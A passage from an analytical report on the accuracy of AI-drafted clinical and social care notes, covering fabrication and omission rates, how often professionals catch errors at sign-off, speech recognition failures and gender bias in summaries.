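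That independence makes the result more useful than most, since suppliers have run many of the other comparisons. In one from 2025, Palm and colleagues found fabrications in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits, according to Fox and colleagues. Palm and colleagues all had ties to the company whose product they were testing. A supplier has little reason to exaggerate its own product's fabrications, so the finding that AI notes contained them more often is fairly credible.

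Each of the two percentages came from a single yes-or-no question about the whole note, so one invented detail would count the same as ten. Doctors may also write down things they saw during an examination or read in the patient's file, and a reviewer who had only the recording could mistake those for fabrications. If that happened here, the doctors' true rate was below 20% and the gap between them and the AI was wider than reported.

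A second preprint from Bergman and colleagues in 2026 compared one company's AI notes with clinicians' notes for 385 simulated consultations across five countries. All its authors had links to that company. According to the results quoted by Fox and colleagues, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, and clinicians working without its help found errors in 6.2%. The company deserves credit for publishing both figures, since it could have chosen whichever suited it. But comparing the 6.2% with an automated count of errors in clinicians' notes would make the AI look far better than it was.

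Asgari and colleagues tried many sets of instructions for the model, and the best produced fewer errors per note than earlier research had found in notes written by people. With one set, GPT-4 made three fabrications and 54 omissions in 25 notes, or about 0.1 and 2.2 per note. The earlier research, by Moramarco and colleagues, had counted an average of one error and four omissions per human note. The comparison is open to a similar objection, because different reviewers made the two counts and Asgari's team tuned its instructions on the same consultations it used to measure success.

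The team also had its own clinicians write notes from the transcripts and checked them in the same way. The clinicians' notes contained slightly more fabrications than the AI's but fewer omissions. However, the clinicians worked from a written transcript, which a doctor who has just seen a patient would not normally have. The study had no outside funding, but everyone who wrote it worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the first set of instructions.

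### Errors in clinicians' own notes

Staff notes are not an accurate standard. Researchers often score AI notes against reference notes, which they treat as the correct answers. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes an audit of 98 reference notes that clinicians had written for two public collections of mock consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in some way that mattered, with an average of 10.7 such differences per note in the British collection and 7.1 in the American one.

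The audit found 1,030 differences in the 53 British notes, including minor ones. Missing facts accounted for 56%. Others were plain errors, or made a tentative remark sound certain. For example, one clinician told a patient "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note recorded a definite diagnosis. The audit graded 345 of the differences as critical, an average of more than six per note.

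A study that marks AI notes against a clinician's incomplete notes will penalise some correct statements and reward some mistakes. If the clinician forgot to write down an allergy that the patient mentioned, an AI note that includes it may appear to contain a fabrication, while one that also omits it will get full marks for that item.

The audit compared doctors' notes with everything important in the transcript, but a good note is often short because the doctor has left things out on purpose. Its count of ten serious errors per note therefore doesn't show that doctors make that many. Moramarco and colleagues had found only about five errors and omissions per human note when working with the same British collection. The number of errors counted depends on the reviewer as much for human notes as for AI notes.

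*Aci-bench*, the paper that introduced the American notes, explains that the visits were originally marketing demonstrations, and that the notes included details from imaginary patient records to make them more realistic. Annotators later marked statements that the conversation did not support, and software removed them. These notes may therefore differ from what a doctor would write after an ordinary appointment.

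Composo, the company behind the census, also carried out this audit and has an interest in showing that the usual way of testing is unreliable. But the notes seem to contain too many differences to serve as an answer key, even if a more lenient reviewer would have dismissed half of them.

Those 10.7 differences can't be compared directly with the 8.9 errors per note that Claude upheld in AI notes under the lenient instruction, because the two counts used different instructions and partly different consultations. The lower count is therefore not evidence that AI does slightly better. Composo could make the comparison properly by running the clinicians' notes through the census method, which it has published in full.

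### What the comparisons settle

Handwritten and typed notes also contain many errors, so errors in AI notes are not enough to show that a service should go back to having staff write them. But the Veterans study is good evidence that an unedited AI draft is usually worse than a note by an attentive clinician. Most of the studies of hospital discharge summaries also found that AI drafts left out more than doctors' versions did.

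For patients, the most important comparison is between the notes that enter the record. Anderson told Federal Practitioner that no research had yet examined AI scribe notes after a clinician had edited them. The New York University experiment with discharge summaries did test edited drafts, and found that the AI versions were more complete but had more false statements. If scribes show the same pattern, their notes would have fewer omissions but more false statements, and whether that was an improvement would depend on the specific errors.

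A better study would assign real visits at random to AI-assisted or ordinary note-taking, let staff finish the notes in their usual time, and have independent reviewers compare both with a recording. There seems to be no study of this kind in social care. Morgan may well be right that his council's records have improved, but finding out would require a sample of visits recorded under both methods.

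## How often professionals catch the errors

Errors in a draft matter to the person receiving care if the professional doesn't remove them before the note enters the record. Few researchers have directly measured how many errors professionals remove. In the best-known experiment, doctors corrected only about a third. Reviewers have done better in some other tests, especially when the mistakes looked wrong or the reviewers already knew the case well. None of the results is good enough for a service to treat a professional's signature as proof that a note is accurate.

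### Eighteen draft replies, four with errors

Biro and his colleagues at MedStar Health, who also audited two AI scribes, published the experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinics each read 18 messages from fictitious patients, along with an AI-drafted reply to each one, and could edit the reply before "sending" it.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts that contained serious errors. One misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third ignored urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered general advice about stomach viruses to the family of a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days.

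Each error got past 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors, according to epocrates. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average doctor missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. One doctor corrected all four faulty drafts, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply with an error. Only five doctors noticed the error in the advice about the child.

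For each faulty draft, seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent it without changing a word. At least 13 failed to correct each error, so at least four must have edited the draft without fixing the error. A service therefore can't assume that someone who edited a draft also checked its facts.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the doctors caught omissions about as often as objective errors, between a quarter and a third of each. The test included only four errors, so this is weak evidence about which kinds are harder to spot.

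PcMED Project reports that 90% of the doctors thought the drafts trustworthy and 75% thought them safe to use. Biro's team suggests that the good drafts may have made the bad ones harder to catch, because people pay less attention to a machine that is usually right. If so, doctors may be even less alert in a real service where dangerous errors are much rarer than four in 18.

Every doctor worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies. It is better evidence of how well doctors correct a bad draft than of how much harm the draft did.

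### What doctors changed in their own patients' notes

In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 volunteer doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 2026). The doctors assessed 356 of the drafts, which covered real patients they had just seen. They found omissions in 18%, fabrications in 11.5%, and real remarks that the scribe had recorded wrongly or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%.

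They judged that 19 of the 356 assessed drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. If the assessed drafts were typical of all 7,545, about 400 had an error this serious, though with such a small sample the number could easily be anywhere from about 260 to 620. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Another told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not suggested.

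The severity scores reflect what matters to a doctor. A draft that left out a discussion of home safety and a recommendation for assisted living scored three out of five, below the threshold for a serious error. For a social worker, those could be the most important facts from the visit.

The pilot can't provide a catch rate, because nobody compared the drafts with recordings. Half of the assessments took place more than 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter more than 21 hours after. An omission that a doctor overlooked counted neither as an error in the draft nor as a failure of review.

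The scribe's supplier also measured how much the doctors edited the drafts. Because of technical problems, figures for individual notes exist for only 960 of the 7,545. The doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in those notes and left 143 of them (15%) unedited. They had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they assessed, so many of the unedited notes may have needed no changes.

The number of words changed is a poor measure of checking. Changing "continue" to "stop" in a 300-word note alters about 0.3% of the words and could prevent a serious drug error, while a doctor who rewrites half the note in her own style may leave a wrong dose in place. But the doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words, and differences in the drafts probably don't explain so wide a range. Some of these doctors must have had very different ideas of what review involves.

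### How much staff say they check

Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, asked staff at a Romanian hospital about their checking of AI output. Of the 126 people in the analysis, 56 used generative AI for paperwork at least once a week. Most used ChatGPT to write letters and discharge summaries, so the answers are mainly about a general chatbot rather than AI scribes.

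These regular users said they checked an average of 70.3% of the AI's outputs line by line before adding them to the record. Almost two-thirds (36 of 56) had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment or safety. This group reported checking 74% of outputs, compared with 64% among the rest. Seeing an error may have made them more careful, or careful users may find more errors. Users who trusted the tools more tended to check less.

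The 70% figure may be too high, because people tend to overstate how conscientious they are. It also doesn't mean that staff ignored the other 30%. They may have skimmed simple letters and concentrated on those with doses in them, which could be a sensible use of limited time. The survey did not distinguish this selective reading from complacency. British social workers have described similarly varied habits in interviews.

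Staff can also miss errors when they check a document line by line. If they caught half the errors in the 70% of outputs they checked and none in the rest, they would catch 35% overall, about the same as in Biro's experiment.

### Where review works better

There is good evidence that review improves AI drafts. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital. Seventeen eye doctors wrote discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated patients, either from scratch or by editing an AI draft. Specialists then scored the documents out of ten without being told which had begun as AI drafts.

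| Document | Unedited AI draft | Doctor's own version | AI draft edited by a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Referral letter | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

The edited drafts scored highest for both types of document, but in the main analysis their lead over the doctors' own versions was statistically significant only for referral letters. Only one specialist scored each case, and the department had helped to develop the tool. The scores also don't show how many errors the doctors left in. But editing raised the drafts' scores by about two points or more, which suggests that sign-off is more than a formality.

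Doctors can also be very good at spotting something that plainly didn't happen. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency doctors in Seoul edited the same 50 AI drafts. An audit found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five doctors removed it, and the least experienced left it in. The conditions made errors easier to catch, because the doctors had written up the same cases by hand only an hour before they saw the drafts.

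Independent reviewers gave the doctors' edited notes slightly lower scores than the untouched drafts for completeness (4.23 against 4.34 out of five) and correctness (4.38 against 4.45). The doctors may have cut useful details while shortening the notes. The differences were no longer significant when Song and colleagues counted only the first time each reviewer saw a case, but they suggest that editing can make a draft worse as well as better.

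The most encouraging result comes from notes made with ordinary speech recognition. O'Kane and colleagues reported that human review reduced clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a fall of about 88%. Misheard words often turn a sentence into nonsense, so they are probably much easier to find than a language model's plausible inventions.

Omissions seem to be harder to catch, even for reviewers looking for them. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked three clinicians to compare AI summaries with the original conversations or hospital notes and highlight anything important that was missing. In 38 reviews without software assistance, the clinicians found an average of 50.4% of the omissions and took 11.4 minutes per review.

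The reviewers may have performed somewhat better than measured. A language model's labels determined which omissions counted, and when two clinicians labelled a sample of the documents, they sometimes disagreed about what was missing. Some "missed" omissions may have been details that the reviewer reasonably thought unimportant. Even so, the reviewers had the source open, clear instructions and far more time than most staff could spend on a note.

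| Test | What reviewers had to go on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biro's message replies | The patient's message and the AI draft | 25–35% of doctors corrected each error |
| Bedi and colleagues | The full source and an instruction to look for omissions | 50.4% of omissions found |
| Song and colleagues | The patient's record and their own recent write-up | Five of six doctors removed the one fabrication |
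| Speech recognition, reported by O'Kane and colleagues | A transcribed note | Significant errors fell by about 88% |

The tests differ too much for these figures to be usefully averaged. Until a service has its own figure, it could reasonably assume that professionals catch between a third and a half of the errors in AI-drafted notes.

### Why errors get past a careful reader

Automation bias can lead professionals to accept a draft's errors and overlook its omissions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made them less accurate than they were without AI. Junior staff and non-specialists were more likely to agree with wrong advice. People also deferred more when an answer was harder to check, which is a particular concern for summaries of long files.

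An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on mammograms (breast X-rays) is a well-known example of automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Sánchez treats this kind of evidence as suggestive because it comes from simulated reading sessions, not ordinary screening.

The result may not apply to care notes. A mammogram is often ambiguous, and its reader has no independent knowledge of whether there is a cancer. A social worker who visited Mrs Ellis knows whether she phoned anyone about a grab rail, so she has a much better reason to reject a false statement. But her task is harder in one way, because a mammogram reader has one suggestion to consider and a note may contain thirty statements, any of which could be wrong. The experiment shows that trained people can accept a machine's mistakes, but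 its figures can't be used as a catch rate for notes.

Fluent text may also make errors harder to catch. A colleague's hurried note often shows signs of haste, such as an abbreviation nobody recognises or an unfinished sentence. A language model writes an invented aspirin allergy as neatly as a real one, so the reader gets no warning. This could help explain why reviewers seem so much better at correcting speech recognition errors than language model errors, although the studies of the two were too different to show it.

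Staff have limited time to check drafts. Clinicians in one simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft, according to O'Kane and colleagues, while the Seoul doctors took a median of 32 seconds for their much shorter notes. If a manager has filled the time saved with extra appointments, staff may have to choose between checking carefully and keeping to schedule. Sánchez notes that attention also declines with tiredness, interruptions and heavy caseloads, which are the conditions that lead services to buy these tools.

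Workers also forget details of a visit. A worker who reviews a draft in the car outside Mrs Ellis's house can probably remember that Mrs Ellis has stopped taking her water tablets. By the evening, after three more visits, the worker may only remember that they talked about medicines. She may then rely mainly on the draft to recall the visit, which makes it harder to notice anything the draft leaves out.

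Biro's experiment found similar catch rates for omissions and objective errors, but this may not hold for visit notes. The doctors in the experiment had the patient's message on the screen, so they could see symptoms that the reply had not addressed. A professional checking a visit note from memory can't make that comparison unless she opens the transcript.

Training may help but is unlikely to be enough. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled even doctors who had been taught about AI. If knowing about automation bias doesn't prevent it, a warning at the top of each draft probably won't either.

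### What simulations leave out

Defenders of sign-off can reasonably object that simulations are unfair to professionals. The doctors in Biro's experiment had never met the patients, and nobody would be harmed by what they sent. A family doctor who knew the child might have recognised the danger at once or phoned the parents. She would also have her reputation and licence to think about.

This objection is partly right, especially for visit notes, because the reviewer was usually at the visit, while the doctors in Biro's study had only a written message. The result probably applies better to how staff check documents about people they barely know, such as many discharge summaries.

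But simulations can also make review look better than it is. The participants knew that researchers would examine their work, and they had no patients waiting. The errors were also more frequent than dangerous errors are likely to be in a good product. It isn't clear whether these differences outweigh the lack of real stakes.

Studies of live use provide some reassurance, though none has measured a catch rate. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York City and found that they used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies, so they weren't accepting everything. But the tool also drafted replies to messages that nobody answered, so an unused draft wasn't necessarily read and rejected. The figure also doesn't show whether the drafts they used contained errors.

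*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics that tested whether doctors who received a chatbot's assessment before a consultation wrote noticeably different notes from doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence against wholesale copying in that setting. However, the doctors were not signing off a draft of their own note, and a comparison of overall patterns could miss an occasional copied error.

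Some patients found mistakes in their records after sign-off, so some errors do get through in practice, but these cases don't show what share of errors do. To measure that share, researchers would have to compare both the draft and the signed note with a recording of the visit.

### How many errors remain

The number of errors that enter the record depends on three things:

residual errors = notes × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

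Suppose a service signs off 10,000 AI-drafted notes a year, 5% of the drafts contain one serious error, and staff catch a third of those errors. The drafts contain 500 serious errors (10,000 × 0.05), and about 333 remain after sign-off (500 × ⅔), or more than six a week. The table shows the results for other assumptions. An error rate of 5% is close to the California doctors' own assessment, and 25% is close to the share of notes with an error in the census by Fox and colleagues, excluding invented identities and dates.

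| Drafts with a serious error | Errors before sign-off | Left if staff catch a third | Left if staff catch half | Left if staff catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 67 | 50 | 10 |
| 5% | 500 | 333 | 250 | 50 |
| 25% | 2,500 | 1,667 | 1,250 | 250 |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. Not every error left after review causes harm, since a later reader may notice it or never need the information. The California rate is probably too low and the census rate too high. The formula also leaves out mistakes that reviewers add while editing.

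A single catch rate can hide important differences between types of error. Suppose the 10,000 drafts contain 200 fabrications and 400 omissions, and staff catch 80% of the fabrications but only 30% of the omissions. The signed notes would still contain 40 fabrications and 280 omissions, so omissions would rise from two-thirds of the errors to seven-eighths. A manager who reads the signed notes would find few false statements and might conclude that review is working well.

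The catch rate may also depend on the error rate. If a supplier cuts its error rate from 4% to 2% and staff catch the same share of errors, residual errors should halve. But if staff come to trust the better tool and their catch rate falls from 60% to 20%, the number of residual errors stays at 160 (10,000 × 0.04 × 0.4 before and 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.8 after). Nobody has shown that attention falls this much in practice. Still, a service that installs a more accurate version should measure the errors in its signed notes again before assuming the notes have improved.

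The formula also gives the share of errors that reviewers must remove for AI drafts to be as accurate as notes staff write themselves. In the San Francisco comparison of discharge summaries, AI drafts had an average of 2.91 errors and doctors' versions had 1.82, so reviewers would need to remove about 37% of the errors in the AI drafts. That is slightly more than the doctors in Biro's study removed, and less than the share of omissions caught with the source open in the study by Bedi and colleagues. Sign-off could therefore make AI-assisted summaries as accurate as ordinary ones and still leave an average of nearly two errors in each.

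## Errors in social care records and the people they affect

No one has published error rates for AI-drafted social care records, so the best evidence of what goes wrong in them comes from interviews. In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute published *Scribe and Prejudice*, a study of AI transcription tools in 17 councils in England and Scotland. CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises people on adult social care, says the study consisted of 39 interviews with social workers and managers between spring and autumn 2025. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, told the CELCIS webinar that the 39 interviews also included some with experts from industry and universities. He mentioned no interviews with people who receive care.

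### What social workers reported

Almost all the social workers said the tools had helped them, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*. The time saved varied enormously, but some told Bruff's team that they could keep to normal working hours for the first time in years. One used the extra time to message children about things like their day at school, which her statutory duties did not require. Any fair judgement of the tools should count this benefit to the children as well as to her.

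Several interviewees had also found invented text. One draft described a person as having symptoms of suicidal ideation, although nobody had mentioned this in the conversation. CARE reports that such warnings have appeared in official records, but in the case Bruff described, the social worker removed the passage before the draft reached the council's system. A false entry like that in a parent's file could count against her for years.

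Other drafts misspelt people's names or named the wrong people. Some included the weather or the family's pets and buried what the social worker thought important, such as a child's distress at her parents' arguments. One social worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

The 39 interviews show that these errors happen, but not how often. An invented mention of suicidal thoughts might occur in one draft in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. The social workers could describe only errors they or their colleagues had noticed. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Imogen Parker, 2026) reports that checking a draft took some staff minutes and others hours, so the number of errors they noticed probably varied too. Nobody compared the signed records with the recordings, so the study can't show how many more errors the slower reviewers caught.

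### How these records differ from clinic notes

Social work visits can be harder to record than GP appointments, which usually involve two people and last a few minutes. A social worker may spend an hour in a living room with a grandmother, two parents and three children while the television is on. Bruff told the CELCIS webinar that recordings were worse when large families shouted over each other, and that recording in hospitals generally led to poor output. The conversation may also have no obvious order. One social worker quoted in BASW's *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies* doubted that a transcript of her casual, "dotted around" conversations would be useful to her.

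The people in the room often disagree, and the record has to preserve the disagreement. Suppose Mrs Ellis's daughter says that her mother isn't coping, and Mrs Ellis says she manages perfectly well. A draft that reads "Mrs Ellis is struggling to manage at home" has support in the transcript, so a check for fabrications might pass it. But it turns the daughter's opinion into a finding and leaves out Mrs Ellis's own view. Social workers often can't settle a disagreement the way a clinician sometimes can with a blood test, so the next reader needs to know who said what.

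A person's exact words can also be evidence. In an invented example, a seven-year-old says, "I sleep in the car when Mum's friend comes." A draft that records "some disruption to sleep" is a reasonable summary in a clinical style, but it gives no one a reason to ask about the friend. AI scribes could help. Stephen Morgan of Dumfries and Galloway Council pointed out that he can ask the tool what a particular person said about a topic and get their actual words, which few note-takers could manage without shorthand. The worker still has to copy those words into the record within 90 days, after which his council's supplier normally deletes the transcript.

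Some recordings contain only the social worker's voice. When people didn't want a visit recorded, some social workers dictated their notes into the tool afterwards. The transcript then contains only what the worker remembered to mention. If she forgot the child's remark about the car, it would be missing from both the recording and the draft, and an auditor who compared the two would not notice the omission.

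Courts, and the safeguarding teams that protect people from abuse and neglect, use these records to make decisions that are hard to reverse. A court may have to decide where a child will live based partly on notes by someone who has since left the job. Bruff asked how much weight a court should give to an AI-generated record compared with a manual one, and argued that decision-makers should be able to tell which they are reading. Councils that ban the tools from statutory work avoid that question. The exclusions CASCAIDr lists include safeguarding and decisions about whether someone has the mental capacity to make a choice.

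Adults who grew up in care may ask for their files decades later to find out why they moved home or who looked after them. BASW quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute on how records help people understand their lives and seek redress. Morgan believes people who ask in future will find a fuller account of their early years. But an adult who finds a false statement about her mother may have nobody left to ask about it.

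These later readers also make it harder to decide what is irrelevant. Morgan said that his tool's general meeting template keeps remarks about the weather and the football, while its formal supervision template removes them. A paragraph about the family dog gets in the way of a duty worker looking for signs of danger, but it might be the only record of the dog when the child reads the file at 30. A service that asks its supplier for shorter notes may therefore make the record safer for the duty worker to use while removing details that matter to the child later.

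### A doll in a court report

One of the best-documented cases of an AI-written error reaching a court comes from Victoria, Australia. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), from the state's privacy regulator, OVIC, describes a report that a worker drafted for the Children's Court in 2023. The report concerned a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences, though not against the child. The court had already removed the child under interim orders and needed a risk assessment before making a final order.

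Part of the report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. A later part listed the same doll as a strength of the parents because they had provided "age-appropriate toys". OVIC concluded that ChatGPT had failed to take account of the context. Reports of this type have to cover family strengths, so the model may have filled that section with whatever material it had.

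An audit that checks statements one at a time could easily miss this mistake. The child did have a doll, and a doll is a suitable toy for a young child. The draft was wrong about the doll's significance, and a reader could see that only by comparing two parts of the report. The department responsible for child protection told OVIC that the passage made the risk of sexual and psychological harm look less severe than it was.

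The worker said they checked ChatGPT's output and modified it where necessary. The team manager then reviewed the report and signed it off. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, one of the department's lawyers noticed the unusual language and questioned the risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. OVIC found that the errors had not changed any decision about the child.

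The lawyer became suspicious partly because the report contained American spelling, sentences that were too elaborate for a court report, and others that made no sense. A reader today might not get those clues. Dumfries and Galloway gives its supplier examples of good local case notes to imitate, which should improve the drafts but would also make a mistake like this one look more like a colleague's work.

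The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them. This figure doesn't measure errors, and it is an uncertain count of use because the reviewers relied on signs such as overly positive or sophisticated language. They sometimes disagreed about whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from poor practice. They thought none of the other documents had distorted the assessment of risk as badly as the court report, and OVIC agreed after seeing nine examples.

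One published example describes a family home with "empty pizza boxes", mildew on the bathroom walls and a musty smell. The worker may have observed all of this, but a language model told only that the house was dirty could easily have produced the same details. OVIC doesn't establish which happened. The department couldn't check because it had no access to what its staff had typed into ChatGPT, so a parent who disputed the description couldn't have had it compared with the worker's prompt.

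OVIC ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff until 5 November 2026. The case is limited evidence about current AI scribes, since it involved an older general chatbot that the worker used without specific rules or training. An official scribe at least keeps a recording for a few weeks or months. But the worker and the manager both let the passage through, and services that use newer tools depend on the same kind of review.

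### Speech that the software gets wrong

An AI scribe drafts from a transcript, so people whose speech is hard to transcribe start at a disadvantage. Aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, can make someone repeat words, break off partway through them or slur them. *AphaVoice* (2026) cites earlier research in which speech recognition had word error rates of 20% to 60% for people with aphasia, averaging 38%. At that average, a 40-word answer would contain about 15 errors, compared with two or three at the 6% typical of professional transcribers.

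Those errors include harmless ones, because a missing "um" counts as much as a missing "not". AphaVoice trained a speech generator to imitate people with aphasia and examined how a recogniser handled its output. Missing words made up 43–49% of the errors, and wrong words, such as "depots" for "departs", made up 31–35%. The voices were synthetic, so these results are better evidence about the kinds of error than about how often real people would experience them.

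Missing words could easily change an answer. Suppose a social worker asks a man who has had a stroke who should help with his money, and he says, "My son, no, no, not, daughter." If the speech recogniser drops the middle, the transcript reads "My son, daughter", and the language model may write that he would like both of his children to help. That sentence would show neither his difficulty speaking nor his objection to his son.

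Speech recognition can also invent words. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues studied Whisper, OpenAI's 2022 speech recognition model. They found unsupported text in about 1% of its transcripts, and about 38% of those cases included potentially harmful or misleading statements, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). The rate was higher for speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia.

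Even at a rate of 1%, invented text can be common in long visits. If a tool split an hour's conversation into 120 half-minute pieces, and 1% of them contained invented text, there would be about one invention per visit on average. This is only an illustration, since products divide recordings differently and may remove silences first.

Later research suggests that silence and background noise remain a problem. Barański and colleagues (2025), whose results the same paper cites, tested a newer version of Whisper on audio without speech. It produced text for 40.3% of the clips, often repeated acknowledgements or phrases typical of subtitles. If Mrs Ellis says nothing when the worker asks whether her daughter can keep her bank card, an invented "okay" in the transcript would look like consent.

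*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes Whisper as still the default open speech recognition model in September 2026, and as extremely good at transcribing actual speech. Developers have trained other recognisers on its transcripts, so those may have the same fault. Councils would need to ask their suppliers which recogniser they use and how it handles long pauses.

Older people's short answers may cause similar trouble. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025) tested speech recognition on Dutch older adults and examined the 50 worst transcripts, which had word error rates of at least 200%. A rate that high means the software added at least as many words as the person had spoken. Five of ten published examples had no clear connection in sound or meaning with what the person said, and two of those five probably came from phrases in the video transcripts used to train Whisper.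 The researchers picked the worst transcripts, so these examples don't show how common such failures are. Dementia can also lead to long pauses and very short answers, so some people with dementia probably face the same problem, though neither test measured it.

Accents and languages add to the disparity. Bruff told the CELCIS webinar that academic research had found worse performance for some accents and for people whose first language isn't English. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* tested Whisper on 20 clips in each of 58 languages and reports that it got at least 15% of characters wrong in 23 of them. Transcription is harder still when families switch between languages within a sentence. An interpreter can help but may also make mistakes, and the two scribes in the simulation described earlier repeated more than half of the interpreters' mistakes.

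Meers and colleagues cite research suggesting that visiting nurses save time by dictating notes on the spot instead of returning to a computer, and that speech recognition is less accurate for some accents, dialects and speech disorders. Home care workers who dictate daily notes in a second language may therefore spend longer correcting them. Audio recordings also don't capture what disabled people communicate by signing or pointing at pictures.

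Dictating afterwards could also help the man with aphasia. The note would probably contain fewer errors, because the recogniser would have only the social worker's clear speech to transcribe. But it would be her account of what he wanted, without his own words.

### The same case notes for a man and a woman

A summary can treat people unfairly without stating anything false. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested for this using real assessments of older people from a London council, written between 2010 and 2020. Each described a person's care needs in 200 to 500 words. Rickman used a language model to make a second version of each with only the gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Software then discarded pairs whose versions differed in the number of sentences or words, leaving 617 pairs.

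The test uses a standard called counterfactual fairness. A model is fair to a person by this standard if its output would be equally likely had the person's gender been different and nothing else had changed:

P(Ŷ with gender a = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ with gender a′ = y | A = a, X = x)

Here A is the person's actual gender, X is everything else in the record, Ŷ is the model's output and y is any possible output. Summaries are harder to compare than numbers such as insurance premiums, so Rickman compared their tone, the topics they covered and the words they used. He considered three tools for measuring tone and rejected one because it gave different scores to original notes that differed only in gender.

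Four models summarised both versions of every record at six different length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, showed no significant differences between men and women. Google's Gemma, released the same year, showed the largest differences. Its summaries for men were more negative in tone, gave more attention to physical and mental health, and described conditions more directly. LSE reports that words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared more often for men.

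Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says* reports that Gemma summarised an 84-year-old man who lived alone as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the same notes described a woman, it wrote: "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." The more favourable description could mean she gets less support, because councils allocate care according to need. A manager who reads 20 such summaries to decide whom to see first might reasonably put the man ahead of her.

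The social worker who signs off the woman's summary would have trouble noticing the bias, because they see only one version and its statements may all be defensible. The bias becomes visible only when someone runs the same notes through the model with the gender changed, which a supplier or council could do but an individual reviewer normally can't.

The study doesn't show that women have received less care because of these tools. Nobody made decisions based on the summaries, and it isn't clear which models councils use. Rickman tested small models that could run on a consumer graphics card, and Google responded that Gemma had since reached its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care*. The results for Llama 3 suggest that this bias is avoidable, but a council can't assume that its own model is free of it, or that a fair model will stay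 fair after an update.

Rickman also excluded notes that mentioned domestic violence, where gender could matter a great deal, because changing the pronouns would not have produced a comparable case. He used social workers' assessments, so the findings may not apply to care home daily notes, which are shorter and record different things. The test covered only gender. A council could adapt it to compare summaries by ethnicity or disability, though these would be harder to change in a record without changing the facts about a person's needs.

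### What carers considered fair

People may object to how a service makes a record even if the record is accurate. Meers and colleagues recruited 1,127 carers in England for a survey experiment, and 1,102 passed an attention check. The carers read about Alex, who has mobility problems and becomes tearful during an hour-long needs assessment at home. Depending on the version, the social worker typed notes, used an AI summary after checking and correcting it, or used an AI summary without checking it against the recording.

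The carers then rated nine aspects of fairness. The table gives the net agreement (the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed) for six of them.

| The process... | Typed notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed Alex to express themselves | 72.7 | 64.5 | 52.0 |
| Gave the social worker enough information to decide fairly | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
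| Kept Alex's information private | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |
| Treated Alex as a person rather than a case | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| Gave Alex enough control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 |
| Was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |

The scenario told participants that nobody had checked the summary, which helps explain why they gave it low ratings. Real service users rarely get that information. If a social worker skims a draft for two minutes, Mrs Ellis will probably assume that it was properly reviewed.

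The comparison between typed notes and checked summaries is more useful to a council that already requires sign-off. Meers told the webinar that the checked summaries did better on transparency and information, but in the published analysis those differences were not statistically significant. The checked summaries scored significantly lower on privacy, on treating Alex as a person and on collecting only the minimum necessary information. The other six measures showed no significant difference. Checking therefore seems to deal with worries about whether the decision will be fair, but not with discomfort at being recorded.

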